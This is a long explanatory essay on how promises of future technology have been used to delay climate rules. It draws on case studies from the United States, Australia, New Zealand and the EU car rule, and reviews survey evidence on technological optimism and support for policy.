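| Is it our responsibility to act? | individualism (consumers should change their habits); whataboutism (others emit more); the free rider excuse (others will take advantage of us) |
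| Are far-reaching changes necessary? | technological optimism; fossil fuel solutionism (the fossil fuel industry is part of the solution); all talk, little action; no sticks, just carrots |
| Are emission cuts worth the cost? | appeal to social justice (ordinary people will pay); appeal to well-being (living standards will collapse); policy perfectionism (no policy should risk losing public support) |
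| Can we still limit climate change? | change is impossible; doomism (catastrophe is already certain) |

The researchers first listed the twelve types from their own experience. They then refined the list using written testimony to the Massachusetts legislature from 2013 to 2018 and news from Germany, Britain, Norway and the United States. The list therefore shows that people use these arguments, but not how often they do or whether the arguments persuade anyone.

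An argument can also belong to one of the types and still be right. The German carmakers' point that a speed limit would save less than 0.02% of world emissions is whataboutism, and it is true. Lamb and colleagues accept that many of the arguments are partly true and may be made in good faith. They illustrate the appeal to well-being with Lomborg's claim that a rapid exit from fossil fuels would slow the growth that has lifted billions out of poverty. They say such an appeal becomes a delay argument when the speaker ignores the harm of not acting. Lomborg does count that harm, although he estimates it to be low, so the way to answer him is with a better estimate.

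Technological optimism becomes an argument for delay when the optimist concludes that strict rules are unnecessary. Lamb and colleagues say that such optimism may be warranted in some cases, but they object to the unsupported claims that often come with it, for instance that a breakthrough is imminent. They cite, for example, Matt Hancock, then Britain's health secretary, who said he had been told that electric planes were on the horizon.

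"No sticks, just carrots" is a view about what a government may do to its citizens. Someone who holds it would reject a tax on frequent flyers even if cleaner aircraft were never likely. Germany's FDP, for example, praised efficiency but refused to prescribe sustainable behaviour through regulation. "All talk, little action" is about a government's record. A minister who is asked for a new measure points instead to a distant target or to past progress, often a fall in emissions relative to something else.

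The same speech can easily contain all of these arguments, but evidence affects them differently. News that a technology is late should worry a technological optimist, while someone who opposes restrictive measures can ignore it. For instance, slow sales of electric cars have not made opponents of a German speed limit any more willing to support one.

### How models came to rely on promised technologies

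Mitigation deterrence occurs when people cut emissions less, or later, because they expect another technology to limit climate change instead. This can happen without anyone lying. It resembles what insurers call moral hazard, as when someone with fire insurance becomes careless with candles.

McLaren and Markusson's *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* traces this process through three decades of climate diplomacy, which it divides into five phases. In each phase, governments stated the goal differently and different technologies made it look affordable.

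| Phase | How governments stated the goal | Promised technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | stabilise greenhouse gases at a safe level | nuclear power, energy efficiency, forests |
| Kyoto, 1997 | cut emissions by a percentage | efficiency, cleaner fuels, carbon capture |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | stay below a concentration such as 450 ppm | carbon capture, bioenergy with carbon capture |
| Durban and Doha, 2011 to 2012 | stay within a carbon budget | carbon removal, mainly bioenergy with carbon capture |
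| Paris, 2015 | limit warming to 2°C or 1.5°C | more kinds of carbon removal, perhaps followed by solar geoengineering |

Bioenergy with carbon capture means burning plants for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground. The plants took that carbon dioxide from the air as they grew, so the process can in principle remove more than it emits.

Integrated assessment models, the family of climate-economy models that includes Nordhaus's DICE, combined the goals and the technologies. Researchers use many of these models to find the cheapest way to reach a target. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $60 today, and that the researchers treat it as certain that a machine will be able to remove a tonne for $200 in 50 years. At a discount rate of 5%, the later removal costs $17 in today's money, so the cheapest path is to emit now and remove the carbon dioxide later. At 2%,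 it costs $74, so the cheapest path is to cut emissions now.

McLaren and Markusson found the same sequence several times. Modelers added a technology as an option that would make the target cheaper to meet. Governments then cut emissions more slowly than planned, and a few years later modelers could hardly find a way to meet the target without that technology. Carbon capture, for example, allowed a slower move away from coal on paper. In practice, the promise that new fossil power plants would be "CCS-ready", meaning that owners could add capture equipment later, made it easier to keep building them.

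This account of how deterrence could work is convincing, but it doesn't isolate a cause. The national examples come mainly from Britain. McLaren and Markusson describe politicians, modellers and engineers influencing one another, so politicians who disliked strict rules may have asked for the promises. Their list also leaves out solar panels and batteries, which did better than almost anyone had forecast. Lancaster University's press release, *Why relying on new technology won't save the planet*, says that technological promises have delayed climate action. The paper says more cautiously that they enabled delay, which was not necessarily intentional.

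Better science also explains some of the changes. In a shorter account, *A brief history of climate targets and technological promises*, McLaren (2020) acknowledges that the succession of targets might seem to reflect improving knowledge, though he thinks more was going on. The move to carbon budgets, at least, followed from the discovery that warming depends on total emissions.

According to Ensia, McLaren and Markusson also feared that the next generation of models might include proposals to block some sunlight. The pathways in the IPCC's 2022 report did not include such proposals, but they relied heavily on carbon removal.

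### What would show that a promise caused a delay?

When a government drops a rule just after a promise of new technology, the promise may not be the reason, because a government that never meant to act can always find a technology to wait for. To tell whether the promise mattered, we need some evidence of what the government would have done without it.

A promise of technology can postpone a rule only if that rule had a date and a fair chance of passing. It also helps to know where the promise appears. A minister may mention technology in a speech only for effect, but a regulator who rejects a petition has to give reasons that a court can examine, and the figures in a national plan have to add up.

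The most useful evidence of why a government dropped a rule comes when the promised technology is late. If the promise was the reason, we would expect the government to restore the rule. If it turns to another promise or abandons the goal instead, it probably had other reasons. Comparing governments also helps, since several may have heard the same promise and written different rules.

### The United States under George W. Bush

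In his 2000 campaign, Bush promised mandatory limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. He withdrew the promise in March 2001, two months after taking office, in a letter to four senators. A new Energy Department study had found that such a cap would push power companies from coal to gas and make electricity much more expensive. Bush also wrote that the science was incomplete and that no technology for removing and storing carbon dioxide was commercially available. He opposed the Kyoto Protocol because it set no limits for China and India and would, in his view, seriously harm the American economy.

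Bush announced the replacement in February 2002, a voluntary goal of cutting greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of output by 18% in ten years. The government expected a cut of about 14% without any new policy. If the economy grew by 3% a year for ten years, it would end up 34% larger, and the country could emit about 10% more in total (1.34 × 0.82 ≈ 1.10) and still meet the goal. Bush argued that a growing economy pays for clean technology, and said he would consider further measures in 2012 if the country was off track and the science justified them.

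The Bush administration put $1.2 billion into research on hydrogen cars, and Bush said in January 2003 that a child born that day might have one as a first car. That child could drive in 2019, when Americans owned only several thousand of them. The government also planned FutureGen, a $1 billion coal plant that would capture its carbon. The Energy Department cancelled it in January 2008 after its cost had risen sharply, and the Obama administration revived it in another form before giving up in 2015. Instead of returning to the power plant limits after the 2008 cancellation, Bush set a new goal that April of stopping the growth of American emissions by 2025.

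The country did beat the 18% goal, largely because cheap shale gas replaced coal. Federal research in the 1970s and 1980s had helped develop shale gas, so a technology-first policy cut emissions in this case. But shale gas wasn't one of the technologies Bush had promoted for that purpose.

The promise of technology probably didn't keep the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997, before diplomats had finished the treaty, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any agreement that set no limits for developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

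The evidence is stronger for domestic rules. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency rejected a petition to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. It said that it lacked the legal power and would not use it even if it had it, partly because the president preferred research and voluntary cuts. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the agency did have the power, and dismissed its other arguments as a "laundry list of reasons not to regulate". The first federal limits applied to 2012 model-year cars. The promise of technology was therefore part of the official case against a specific rule, although the agency would quite possibly have refused without it.

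### The Asia-Pacific Partnership

In July 2005 the United States and Australia, the two big rich countries outside the Kyoto Protocol, announced a technology pact with China, India, Japan and South Korea. The Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate set up eight task forces to spread cleaner methods in areas such as steel, cement and coal mining. It had no emission targets and no penalties. Canada joined in 2007, and the members ended the partnership in 2011.

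The founders of the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate had a fair argument. The six original members produced about half of the world's emissions, and the Kyoto Protocol set no binding emissions limits for China or India. China would not have signed a binding cap in 2005, and a pact that helped a Chinese steelworks use less coal could reduce emissions more than a strict limit in a small European country.

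Japan belonged to the partnership and also had a binding Kyoto target. Australia ratified Kyoto in December 2007, after an election, and stayed in the partnership. Membership therefore didn't prevent a country from accepting binding limits. The American and Australian governments of 2005 seem to have decided against such limits before the partnership began, rather than because of it. The partnership may have made that decision easier to defend, though this effect is harder to measure.

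### Australia's "technology not taxes" plan

Australia had a carbon price from July 2012 until July 2014, when a conservative government repealed it. In October 2021, days before the UN summit in Glasgow, Prime Minister Scott Morrison published a plan to reach net zero emissions by 2050. Its guiding principles included "technology not taxes" and more choices rather than mandates. The plan divided the work roughly as follows, counting from emissions in 2005:

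| Source of the reduction | Share |
|---|---|
| Cuts already made by 2020 | 20% |
| Technologies on the government's priority list | 40% |
| Worldwide technology trends | 15% |
| Offsets at home and abroad | 10 to 20% |
| Further technology breakthroughs | 15% |

The last line did not specify a technology. Australia emitted a little over 600 million tonnes in 2005, so 15% is more than 90 million tonnes a year, about as much as all Australian transport emitted in 2021.

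Any honest plan for 2050 has a gap like this unspecified 15%, and the Australian government at least published its size. It also committed more than A$20 billion to low-emission technology by 2030 and set price goals, such as hydrogen for less than A$2 a kilogram. The plan's weakness was that it didn't say what would happen if the breakthroughs didn't come. The government promised reviews every five years but added no binding rule, and it kept the official 2030 target that had been in place since 2015.

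Morrison's reasons were partly economic and partly about his own coalition. He said that taxes would raise household bills and send jobs abroad and, like Lomborg, that poorer countries would adopt clean technology only if it was cheap. He also needed the votes of the rural National Party, which feared for mining and farming, and he assured Australians that the plan would not shut down coal or gas production.

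The plan lasted seven months, until Labor won the election of May 2022. Labor wrote a 43% cut in emissions by 2030 into law, and from July 2023 it required just over 200 of the country's largest industrial sites to lower their net emissions by 4.9% a year or buy credits. No technological breakthrough had arrived in the meantime, so a change of majority was enough to bring in binding rules. In November 2025 the Liberals, Morrison's party, gave up the goal of net zero by 2050. They would not have needed to drop the goal if they had only preferred technology to taxes as a way of reaching it.

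### New Zealand and farm methane

Farming produces about half of New Zealand's greenhouse gas emissions, mostly methane that cows and sheep belch. The wait for a technology has been longer there than in any other case.

In 2003 the government proposed a small levy on farmers to pay for research into livestock emissions. Farmers called it a fart tax, and an opposition politician drove a tractor up the steps of Parliament. The government dropped the levy when the industry agreed to help pay for research voluntarily. So the dispute began over who would fund research into technology, before there was any charge on methane emissions.

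New Zealand's Parliament created an emissions trading system in 2008 and planned to include farms from 2013. A new government moved the date to 2015, and in 2012 it postponed the charge on farm emissions indefinitely. It said farmers would have to pay only when practical, affordable ways to cut emissions were available and trading partners had done more to cut their own.

In 2019 the Labour-led government and farming groups agreed to design a price on farm emissions together, to begin in 2025. As a fallback, a 2020 law would put farm emissions into the trading system if the joint effort failed. Farmers would at first have paid for only 5% of their emissions. The two sides couldn't agree on the details, farmers protested again, and the government postponed the price. In 2024 a new conservative coalition removed farming from the trading system before the fallback took effect, and promised a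 different price by 2030. In October 2025 it ruled out a tax on farm methane. It also proposed lowering the 2050 methane target from a cut of 24–47% to a cut of 14–24%.

The coalition's reasons are worth considering. If a levy closed efficient New Zealand farms, other countries might produce the same milk with more emissions. Feed additives that suppress methane work best for cows in barns, which eat a measured ration, while New Zealand's cows graze outdoors. The government put about NZ$400 million into developing better tools, including a vaccine and slow-release capsules. It also cited scientific advice that the lower target would be enough to keep the country's methane from adding to warming.

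Methane stays in the air for about 12 years on average, so delaying methane cuts causes much less permanent warming than delaying carbon dioxide cuts. For the same reason, early methane cuts would have slowed warming quickly.

I expect the farm vote explains more of this history than faith in vaccines does, since protests came before several of the retreats. But unlike a protest, the condition set in 2012 gave the government a standing but temporary-sounding reason not to act. The condition was also partly self-defeating. A methane vaccine doesn't make a cow give more milk, so a farmer has little reason to buy one unless a law, a levy or a dairy company makes it worthwhile.

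### Carbon-neutral fuels and the EU's 2035 car rule

Cars produce about 16% of the EU's carbon dioxide emissions, according to Argus Media's *EU committee mulls revised CO2 targets for cars, vans* (2026). By early 2023 the EU was close to adopting a law that would require new cars to emit no carbon dioxide from 2035. The date follows from the EU's goal of climate neutrality by 2050, because many cars stay on the road for 15 years or more.

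Germany then held up the final vote. Its transport minister, Volker Wissing of the FDP, wanted an exemption for e-fuels, which are made from hydrogen and captured carbon dioxide. Burning e-fuel still emits carbon dioxide, but only as much as was captured to make it. In March 2023 the European Commission agreed that carmakers could keep selling combustion cars after 2035 if the cars ran only on carbon-neutral fuel, as DW reported. Wissing said in a statement carried by The Independent that this preserved "important options for climate-neutral and affordable mobility".

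S&P Global (2023) noted that nobody was yet producing e-fuels on a commercial scale, and Clean Energy Wire reported that most transport experts saw no role for them in cars. A car running on e-fuel needs roughly five times as much electricity per kilometre as a battery car, because making and burning the fuel wastes most of the energy. Any available e-fuel would be better used in aircraft.

Still, the 2023 exemption postponed very little. The 100% target became law, and a carmaker that wanted to keep selling combustion engines had to bet that the fuel would exist. If it didn't, the carmaker would lose money, but the climate would not be harmed.

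Over the next three years the governments and the Commission changed the target. In December 2025 the Commission proposed lowering it to 90% (European Parliament, *CO2 emission performance standards for new light duty vehicles and vehicle labelling*). Carmakers would have to make up for the remaining 10% with low-carbon steel from the EU, e-fuels or biofuels. In October 2026 France and Germany agreed to keep the 90% target but drop the requirement to make up for the other 10%, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Critics warn Franco-German EU car emissions deal would weaken domestic carmakers* (2026).

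The European Parliament's environment committee went further on 4 November, voting 48 to 30 for a cut of 87.5%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026). Carmakers could use credits for low-carbon steel to offset up to another 7.5%. Euronews' *MEPs back further weakening of 2035 car emissions targets* (2026) called the vote a striking U-turn from 2023.

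| Version | Required cut in 2035 | Role of carbon-neutral fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Deal of March 2023 | 100% | the only fuel that a new combustion car may use |
| Commission, December 2025 | 90% | one of the ways to offset the remaining 10% |
| France and Germany, October 2026 | 90% | no duty to offset; cars running on it count as zero-emission |
| Parliament committee, November 2026 | 87.5% | cars running only on it count as zero-emission |
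| Irish draft, December 2026 | 90% | up to 4% of vehicles may run only on it |

Ireland, which holds the EU's rotating presidency, presented the last of these versions on 5 December. Income Magazine's *Statele membre UE sunt aproape de un acord privind noi norme climatice* reports that EU ambassadors were due to discuss it on 9 December, before negotiations with the Parliament. Euronews' *EU moves to water down car emissions rules after Franco-German push* (2026) reports that the plans would also scrap the duty to offset the remaining 10%.

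Lowering the target from 100% to 90% can leave room for more than one new car in ten to have a combustion engine. If a petrol car sold in 2035 emits as much per kilometre as the average new car did in 2021, a 90% target allows one such car in every ten sold. If carmakers instead sell plug-in hybrids with official emissions a third as high, it allows three in ten. The official figure depends on an assumption about how much owners drive on electricity, and the Franco-German paper asks the EU not to revise that assumption before 2030.

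In 2026, Germany mainly argued that its carmakers needed more time. Its reasons were serious and had nothing to do with e-fuels. It said the carmakers were struggling with Chinese competition and American tariffs. Volkswagen was weighing 100,000 job cuts, according to Semafor's *France, Germany are hatching plans to revive auto industry* (2026), and Ford had just announced that it would stop making cars in Germany in 2028, partly because of regulation.

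Supporters of the fuel exemption also argue for fairness between technologies. The Italian lawmaker Massimiliano Salini, who drafted the committee's text, considers it a flaw that the law counts only exhaust emissions. If a fuel is carbon-neutral over its whole life, he sees no reason to forbid the engine. That is sound in principle, but his German ally Peter Liese conceded that e-fuels and biofuels are not completely climate-neutral. The committee's definition would still count cars that use them as climate-neutral.

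Critics of the compromise think it will also hurt the industry. In *Der Verbrennerkompromiss schadet Europa*, Creutzig, Rockström and Niebert (2026) argue that Europe is protecting its established companies at the expense of its industrial future while China takes over the market for electric cars. Creutzig also helped compile the list of delay arguments. German steelmakers objected too, because dropping the duty to offset would remove a reason for carmakers to buy low-carbon steel. The carmakers' association, VDA, complained that the deal still didn't go far enough.

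Trade and jobs explain the 2026 retreat from the 2035 rule much better than the promise of carbon-neutral fuel, which had opened the law to an exception in 2023. In October 2025, France joined Spain in defending the rule, in a paper quoted by European Newsroom that described the future of the European car industry as electric. *France and Germany strike deal to further weaken EU combustion engine phaseout* (Amelang, 2026) reports that France gave way a year later, and that in exchange Germany agreed to support strict "Buy European" rules for public spending. The deal did not involve any advance in e-fuels.

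### Artificial intelligence as the newest promise

At a conference in Washington in October 2024, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said that the world would miss its climate goals anyway because it wasn't organised to meet them. He said he would rather bet on artificial intelligence to solve the problem than hold AI back to save energy. A study that Google commissioned from the Boston Consulting Group in 2023 claimed that AI could help cut world emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that wide use of existing AI applications could save about 5% of energy-related emissions in 2035, well above what data centres emit, but it said that nothing under way would ensure such use.

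The electricity use is more certain than the savings. The agency estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and in November 2026 it expected the figure to reach 1,000 by 2030. AI may well speed up research on batteries or fusion, and data centres still use only a small share of the world's electricity. But Schmidt's bet has the same weakness as other technology promises, because someone still has to install a heat pump after its design improves. The bet also presents a false choice, since a power company can run data centres on clean electricity, and a government can require this without limiting what anyone does with AI.

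### A date, a budget and a fallback

A government that relies on future technology in good faith should be able to state three things:

- **A date** by which the technology will have cut emissions by a given number of tonnes.
- **A budget**, meaning money that somebody has committed to developing and installing it.
- **A fallback rule** that takes effect automatically if the date passes and the tonnes are missing.

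| Decision | Date | Budget | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2002 | 2012 | federal research money | a promise to consider further measures |
| Asia-Pacific Partnership | none | modest public funding | none |
| Australia, 2021 | 2050 | more than A$20 billion by 2030 | none |
| New Zealand, law of 2020 | 2025 | joint work with farmers | farms enter the trading system |
| New Zealand, 2025 | 2050 | about NZ$400 million | none |
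| EU fuel exemption, 2023 | 2035 | left to industry | carmakers can't sell the cars |
| EU draft, December 2026 | 2035 | left to industry | none for the remaining 10% |

Most of these governments had a date and some money, so the fallback distinguishes the cases. A fallback never takes effect if the technology works, so a minister who is confident of a breakthrough by 2035 gives up very little by agreeing to a levy that starts in 2036 only if the breakthrough hasn't happened.

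The date should come with an early check, such as a number of plants that must be working by 2030, because the people who set a target for 2050 will have left office before it can be missed. The government should also reduce the emissions savings it expects in line with the technology's record. Carbon capture's past completion rate is about 12%, so a government that counts on it to save 10 million tonnes a year should expect about 1.2 million and prepare other measures for the rest.

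The test has limits. New Zealand's 2020 law had a real fallback, but a later parliament repealed it. No legislature can bind its successors, though a fallback at least forces them to vote publicly for a delay instead of letting a deadline slip. A fallback also fails if it cannot be met, which is why California had to abandon its first quotas for electric cars.

Governments can also impose the rule first and ease the burden later through technology. A price on methane does this without any special clause. A farmer whose cows belch less methane pays less, and owes almost nothing if the vaccine works well enough.

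## Are technological optimists less willing to support present measures? Evidence from surveys

A minister who postpones a climate rule because better technology is coming needs voters to accept that reason. In surveys, people who expect technology to solve climate change seem less willing to make personal sacrifices now, but evidence on whether they are also less willing to accept taxes and bans is thin and mixed. It is also unclear whether optimism makes people reluctant to act, or whether people who are already reluctant convince themselves that technology will solve the problem.

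### "Technology will solve it" and "I needn't change"

Researchers often measure technological optimism with a single statement. *Emotional reactions to climate change* (Böhm, Pfister and colleagues, 2023) uses a 2016 survey in which about 4,000 people in France, Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that "science and technology will eventually solve our problems with ...". The statement doesn't specify what anyone should do in the meantime, so someone who agrees may expect strict standards to bring the technology about, or may think it will arrive whatever governments do.

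The psychologist Robert Gifford included "technosalvation" among 29 psychological barriers to climate action, which he called the dragons of inaction. He and two colleagues later turned the list into a questionnaire. Vieira, Castro and Souza (2023) translated it and gave it to 937 people in Portugal for *Psychological barriers moderate the attitude-behavior gap for climate change*. Each person first picked something they thought they should do more often, such as driving less or eating less meat. They then rated a series of excuses, including the technosalvation excuse that there was little point in changing because innovators would solve environmental problems.

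Participants in the Portuguese study generally rejected that excuse, rating it 1.90 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. However, the researchers recruited mainly through a university mailing list and social media, and most participants were very worried about the climate. The statement is also a flawed measure because it already includes a refusal to act, so we would expect people who agree with it to do less. A link between inaction and the plainer statement would be more informative.

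People express both beliefs when they describe their hopes in their own words. In *Understanding what Australians find fearful and hopeful about climate change*, some participants hoped for "technological advances", while one hoped for solutions that would not require "people to change their habits".

People may answer differently when asked what *can* be done about climate change than when asked what *will* be done. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports on a March 2026 poll of Americans who think climate change is doing the country at least some harm. Of these, 69% said large technology companies *can* do a lot to reduce the effects of climate change, but only 20% thought it extremely or very likely that new technology *will* address most of the problems within 30 years.

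### How common the belief is

In 2019, technological optimism was a minority view in all three countries that Spence, Cox and Pidgeon (2021) studied in *Exploring cross-national public support for the use of enhanced weathering*. They gave about 1,000 people in each country the same statement used in the 2016 survey.

| Country, 2019 | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32% | 34% | 30% |
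| United Kingdom | 30% | 37% | 27% |
| Australia | 28% | 34% | 34% |

In 2016 the average answers were also close to the middle of the scale, from 2.69 in France to 3.32 in Norway. Many people apparently have no firm opinion, which is reasonable for a question about inventions that don't exist yet.

In the Pew Research Center's detailed results (2026), another 44% thought it somewhat likely that technology would address most of the problems, and about a third thought it unlikely. People were more confident that everyday life would have to change a lot: half thought this extremely or very likely, and another third somewhat likely. Together, these answers mean that about half of the respondents or more thought both outcomes at least somewhat likely, so expecting a technical solution didn't rule out expecting to change how they live.

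Democrats and Republicans largely agreed that technology was not very likely to solve most of the problem. But Pew asked only the three-quarters of Americans who see at least some harm from climate change, which left out most Republicans aged 50 and over. Because of this exclusion and the different wording, we also cannot tell whether Americans' optimism about technology has fallen since 2019.

### Optimists and personal sacrifice

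The strongest evidence that optimists are less willing to act comes from the Netherlands. *Techno-Optimism Reduces Willingness to Address Climate Change* uses a sample of 23,395 people, weighted to match the Dutch population. It defines techno-optimism as the belief that innovation *alone* is enough, and examines whether people would give 1% of their monthly household income to address climate change. Techno-optimism lowered the probability of saying yes by 18.7% (95% confidence interval 15.6 to 20.7%). The effect was much smaller on the political right, where few people were willing to pay anyway.

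That is a substantial difference, but giving money is not the same as supporting a binding rule. Someone may refuse to donate and still vote for a carbon tax, because others would have to pay it too.

*Techno-optimistic scientists take fewer climate actions* reports a similar pattern in a survey of 9,199 scientists in 115 countries. Those who thought technology would largely solve climate change were 28% less likely to take part in civic climate action and 20% less likely to have made lifestyle changes that greatly reduce emissions. Optimism was most common in the applied and natural sciences and among scientists on the political right. Some optimists may regard their own work on the technology as their contribution, so they aren't necessarily doing less overall.

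In *Techno-Optimism and Farmers' Attitudes Toward Climate Change Adaptation*, Gardezi and Arbuckle (2020) surveyed nearly 5,000 grain farmers in the American Midwest. Farmers with more faith in human ingenuity were less supportive of adapting to climate change and more inclined to put it off, which resembles the argument for waiting. This was true even though they had a personal interest in adapting, since adaptation mostly protects the farmer's own land.

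The Portuguese results are weaker. Vieira and colleagues found that people with more psychological barriers were less likely to act on their environmental concern in their choices about food, waste, water, and electricity. They found no such effect for driving or flying, where changing habits would often save much more carbon. Their barrier score also combines the technology excuse with 20 others, such as lack of time and fear of what friends might think, so it can't show the effect of technological optimism alone.

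### Taxes, subsidies and carbon removal

In the 2016 survey, the countries most optimistic about technology liked climate taxes most. If optimism turned whole countries against these taxes, those countries should have liked them least. The table gives average answers on the scale from 1 to 5. The tax column combines fossil fuel taxes with higher electricity prices, and the subsidy column combines renewable energy with home insulation.

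| Country | Technology will solve it | Support for taxes and higher prices | Support for subsidies | Willing to use much less energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2.69 | 2.06 | 3.70 | 4.03 |
| Germany | 2.84 | 2.13 | 3.49 | 3.42 |
| United Kingdom | 3.11 | 2.46 | 3.62 | 3.51 |
| Norway | 3.32 | 2.66 | 3.78 | 3.69 |

The four countries rank in the same order for optimism and for support for taxes. This isn't good evidence that optimism makes people support taxes, because four countries are a very small sample and Norway is unusual in many ways, including its abundant hydropower. The rankings also compare national averages, so the optimists within each country could still be the ones who oppose the taxes.

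The data from Böhm and colleagues offer little evidence for the common concern that optimism makes people complacent and stops them demanding action. Optimists were less worried about the climate, but the correlation was only −0.06, where −1 would be a perfect negative relationship. Worry correlated at 0.27 with support for taxes and higher prices. Even if both links were causal, the effect of optimism on this support through reduced worry would be about −0.06 × 0.27, or −0.016, which is practically nothing. Optimists were also slightly more hopeful, but hope had almost no relationship with support for either taxes or subsidies.

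A Korean study also found little link between technological optimism and support for present measures. *Searching for New Human Behavior Model in Explaining Energy Transition* (Oh, Kim and Kim, 2022) examined support for replacing nuclear power with renewables and willingness to pay for the change. It compared predictors using standardised coefficients, which show how many standard deviations the outcome changes when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. Optimism about science and technology was not among the four strongest predictors of either outcome. The fourth-strongest coefficient was 0.146 for support and 0.099 for willingness to pay, so the coefficients for optimism must have been smaller. However, nuclear power is also an advanced technology, so Korean optimists may have had reasons to favour both nuclear power and renewables.

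Technological optimists tend to be more supportive than other people when the measure is itself a new technology. Spence and colleagues asked about enhanced weathering, a form of carbon removal in which farmers spread crushed rock on their fields to absorb carbon dioxide. After accounting for age, gender, education, concern about the climate and several opinions of the method, they found optimists supported it slightly more, with coefficients of 0.06 to 0.07, compared with more than 0.4 for a general good feeling about the method. In a larger survey of 7,501 people in several countries, *Public support for novel carbon removal hinges on procedural and distributive fairness* found techno-optimism among the strongest correlates of support for carbon removal projects.

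Technological optimists may readily support research grants and demonstration plants, even if they are reluctant to pay more for petrol. Studies that relate technological optimism to support for a specific ban or product standard are much harder to find, although those are the rules that carmakers and ministers have most often wanted to postpone. No survey seems to have tested whether optimism about artificial intelligence goes with opposition to climate policy.

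Botta, Jansson and Richter (2026) argue in *Pareto climate economics* that optimism makes people more likely to agree on moderate policies. In their model, doing nothing leads to serious damage and doing everything possible leads to little, but the result of a moderate effort is very uncertain. A pessimist expects a moderate effort to achieve hardly anything and so prefers one of the extremes, while an optimist expects it to prevent most of the damage at a reasonable cost. The model covers trust and optimism in general, including confidence that governments will carry out their plans, and the researchers have not tested it with a survey. If they are right, optimists would be less keen than activists on the strictest rules but keener than other people on a modest carbon tax, and a simple correlation between optimism and policy support could hide both differences.

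### Fairness, effectiveness and ideology

Other beliefs predict support for climate rules better than technological optimism does. *Meta-analyses of fifteen determinants of public opinion about climate change taxes and laws* (Bergquist, Nilsson and colleagues, 2022) combined 89 datasets covering 119,465 people in 33 countries. The best predictors were how fair and how effective people thought a policy would be. Age, gender and other demographic factors mattered little.

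Fairness may matter most to public support. *Limiting support for environmental policies* reports experiments in which unfairness was a bigger barrier to support than cost or ineffectiveness. Unfairness may also be a barrier in the Netherlands, where most people consider climate policy unjust and willingness to contribute is falling, according to NL Times' *Dutch think climate policy spares major polluters, want to contribute less* (2026). A person who feels that big companies are avoiding their share might refuse to give 1% of their income and also say that engineers should solve the problem, but the refusal would have more to do with resentment than with faith in engineers.

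*Key predictors for climate policy support and political mobilization* (Montfort, 2023) analysed a Swiss survey from just before the 2021 referendum, in which 51.6% of voters rejected a stricter climate law. Beliefs about whether policies work and preferences for particular kinds of policy, such as subsidies or taxes, best predicted people's answers. Party affiliation was a relatively weak predictor once the model included these beliefs and preferences.

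Political ideology affects ordinary citizens' support for climate policy less than the American debate might suggest. Across 60 countries, *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* found that more liberal people supported climate policy more, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation. When the researchers split each country's participants in half by ideology, average support was 70.5 in the more liberal half and 67.1 in the more conservative half.

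Politicians are more divided, and they differ more over price rises than over subsidies. *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians* estimates both the direct link between ideology and support for a policy and the indirect link through disbelief in man-made climate change. When the two are added together, a politician one standard deviation further to the right is about 0.39 standard deviations less supportive of higher air ticket prices and about 0.27 less supportive of subsidies for electric cars.

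The outcomes differ too much for an exact ranking. Still, the Dutch and scientist surveys suggest that technological optimism is noticeably related to what people will do or give up themselves. There is no evidence yet that it explains their views on laws about as well as fairness or effectiveness does.

### Does the optimism come first?

People who dislike regulation for reasons unrelated to technology, such as its cost or a belief in small government, may find it uncomfortable to accept that climate change is serious and still oppose every rule to limit it. Believing that technology will solve the problem removes that discomfort. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion they want to be true.

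Suppose a survey covers 1,000 people, of whom 400 dislike regulation and 600 don't mind it. In the first group, 50% are technological optimists and 20% support a fuel tax. In the second, 20% are optimists and 60% support the tax. Within each group, optimists and everyone else support the tax equally often, so optimism has no effect. Across the whole survey, however, 35% of optimists support the tax, compared with 48% of everyone else, because optimists are more likely to dislike regulation.

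The survey will nevertheless find 320 optimists, of whom 112 (35%) support the tax. Of the other 680 people, 328 (48%) support it. A newspaper could truthfully report that optimists are 13 percentage points less likely to support a fuel tax, even though persuading them to give up their optimism would not increase support for it.

Researchers can deal with this by comparing people who have the same attitude to regulation, provided they measure that attitude well. Self-placement on a left–right scale is only a rough substitute. The Dutch study uses a structural causal model, in which researchers specify what they think causes what and then adjust for the common causes. Its estimate is causal only if the model leaves out nothing important. The effect was larger among people who were not on the right, which is evidence against the idea that optimism merely reflects right-wing politics. However,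 left-wing voters can also be reluctant to pay and welcome a reason not to.

The best-known evidence that people adjust their beliefs to suit their policy preferences comes from *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014). In one experiment, Americans read a statement that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. Some then read about government regulation as a solution, such as a tax on emissions, and others about free-market solutions, such as green technology. They then said how much warming they expected. Among Republicans, 55% expected at least the stated rise when the solution was green technology, but only 22% did when it was regulation. The proposed solution made no difference to Democrats' answers.

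Campbell and Kay found the same tendency on the left in a study about crime. People who favoured gun control were more likely to play down violent break-ins after reading that looser gun laws would help. So the effect seems to depend on disliking the solution, not on being conservative.

The experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each, and splitting them by party made the groups smaller still. Later studies with different designs give the idea some support. Dixon, Hmielowski and Ma (2017) found that a message about free-market solutions made American conservatives more likely to accept climate change. Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland (2020), in "Don't Tell Me What to Do", gave 1,915 people messages about dealing with climate change. Advice to change their own behaviour made people less willing to do so and weakened their belief that climate change was speeding up. Neither study repeats the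 original experiment exactly, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

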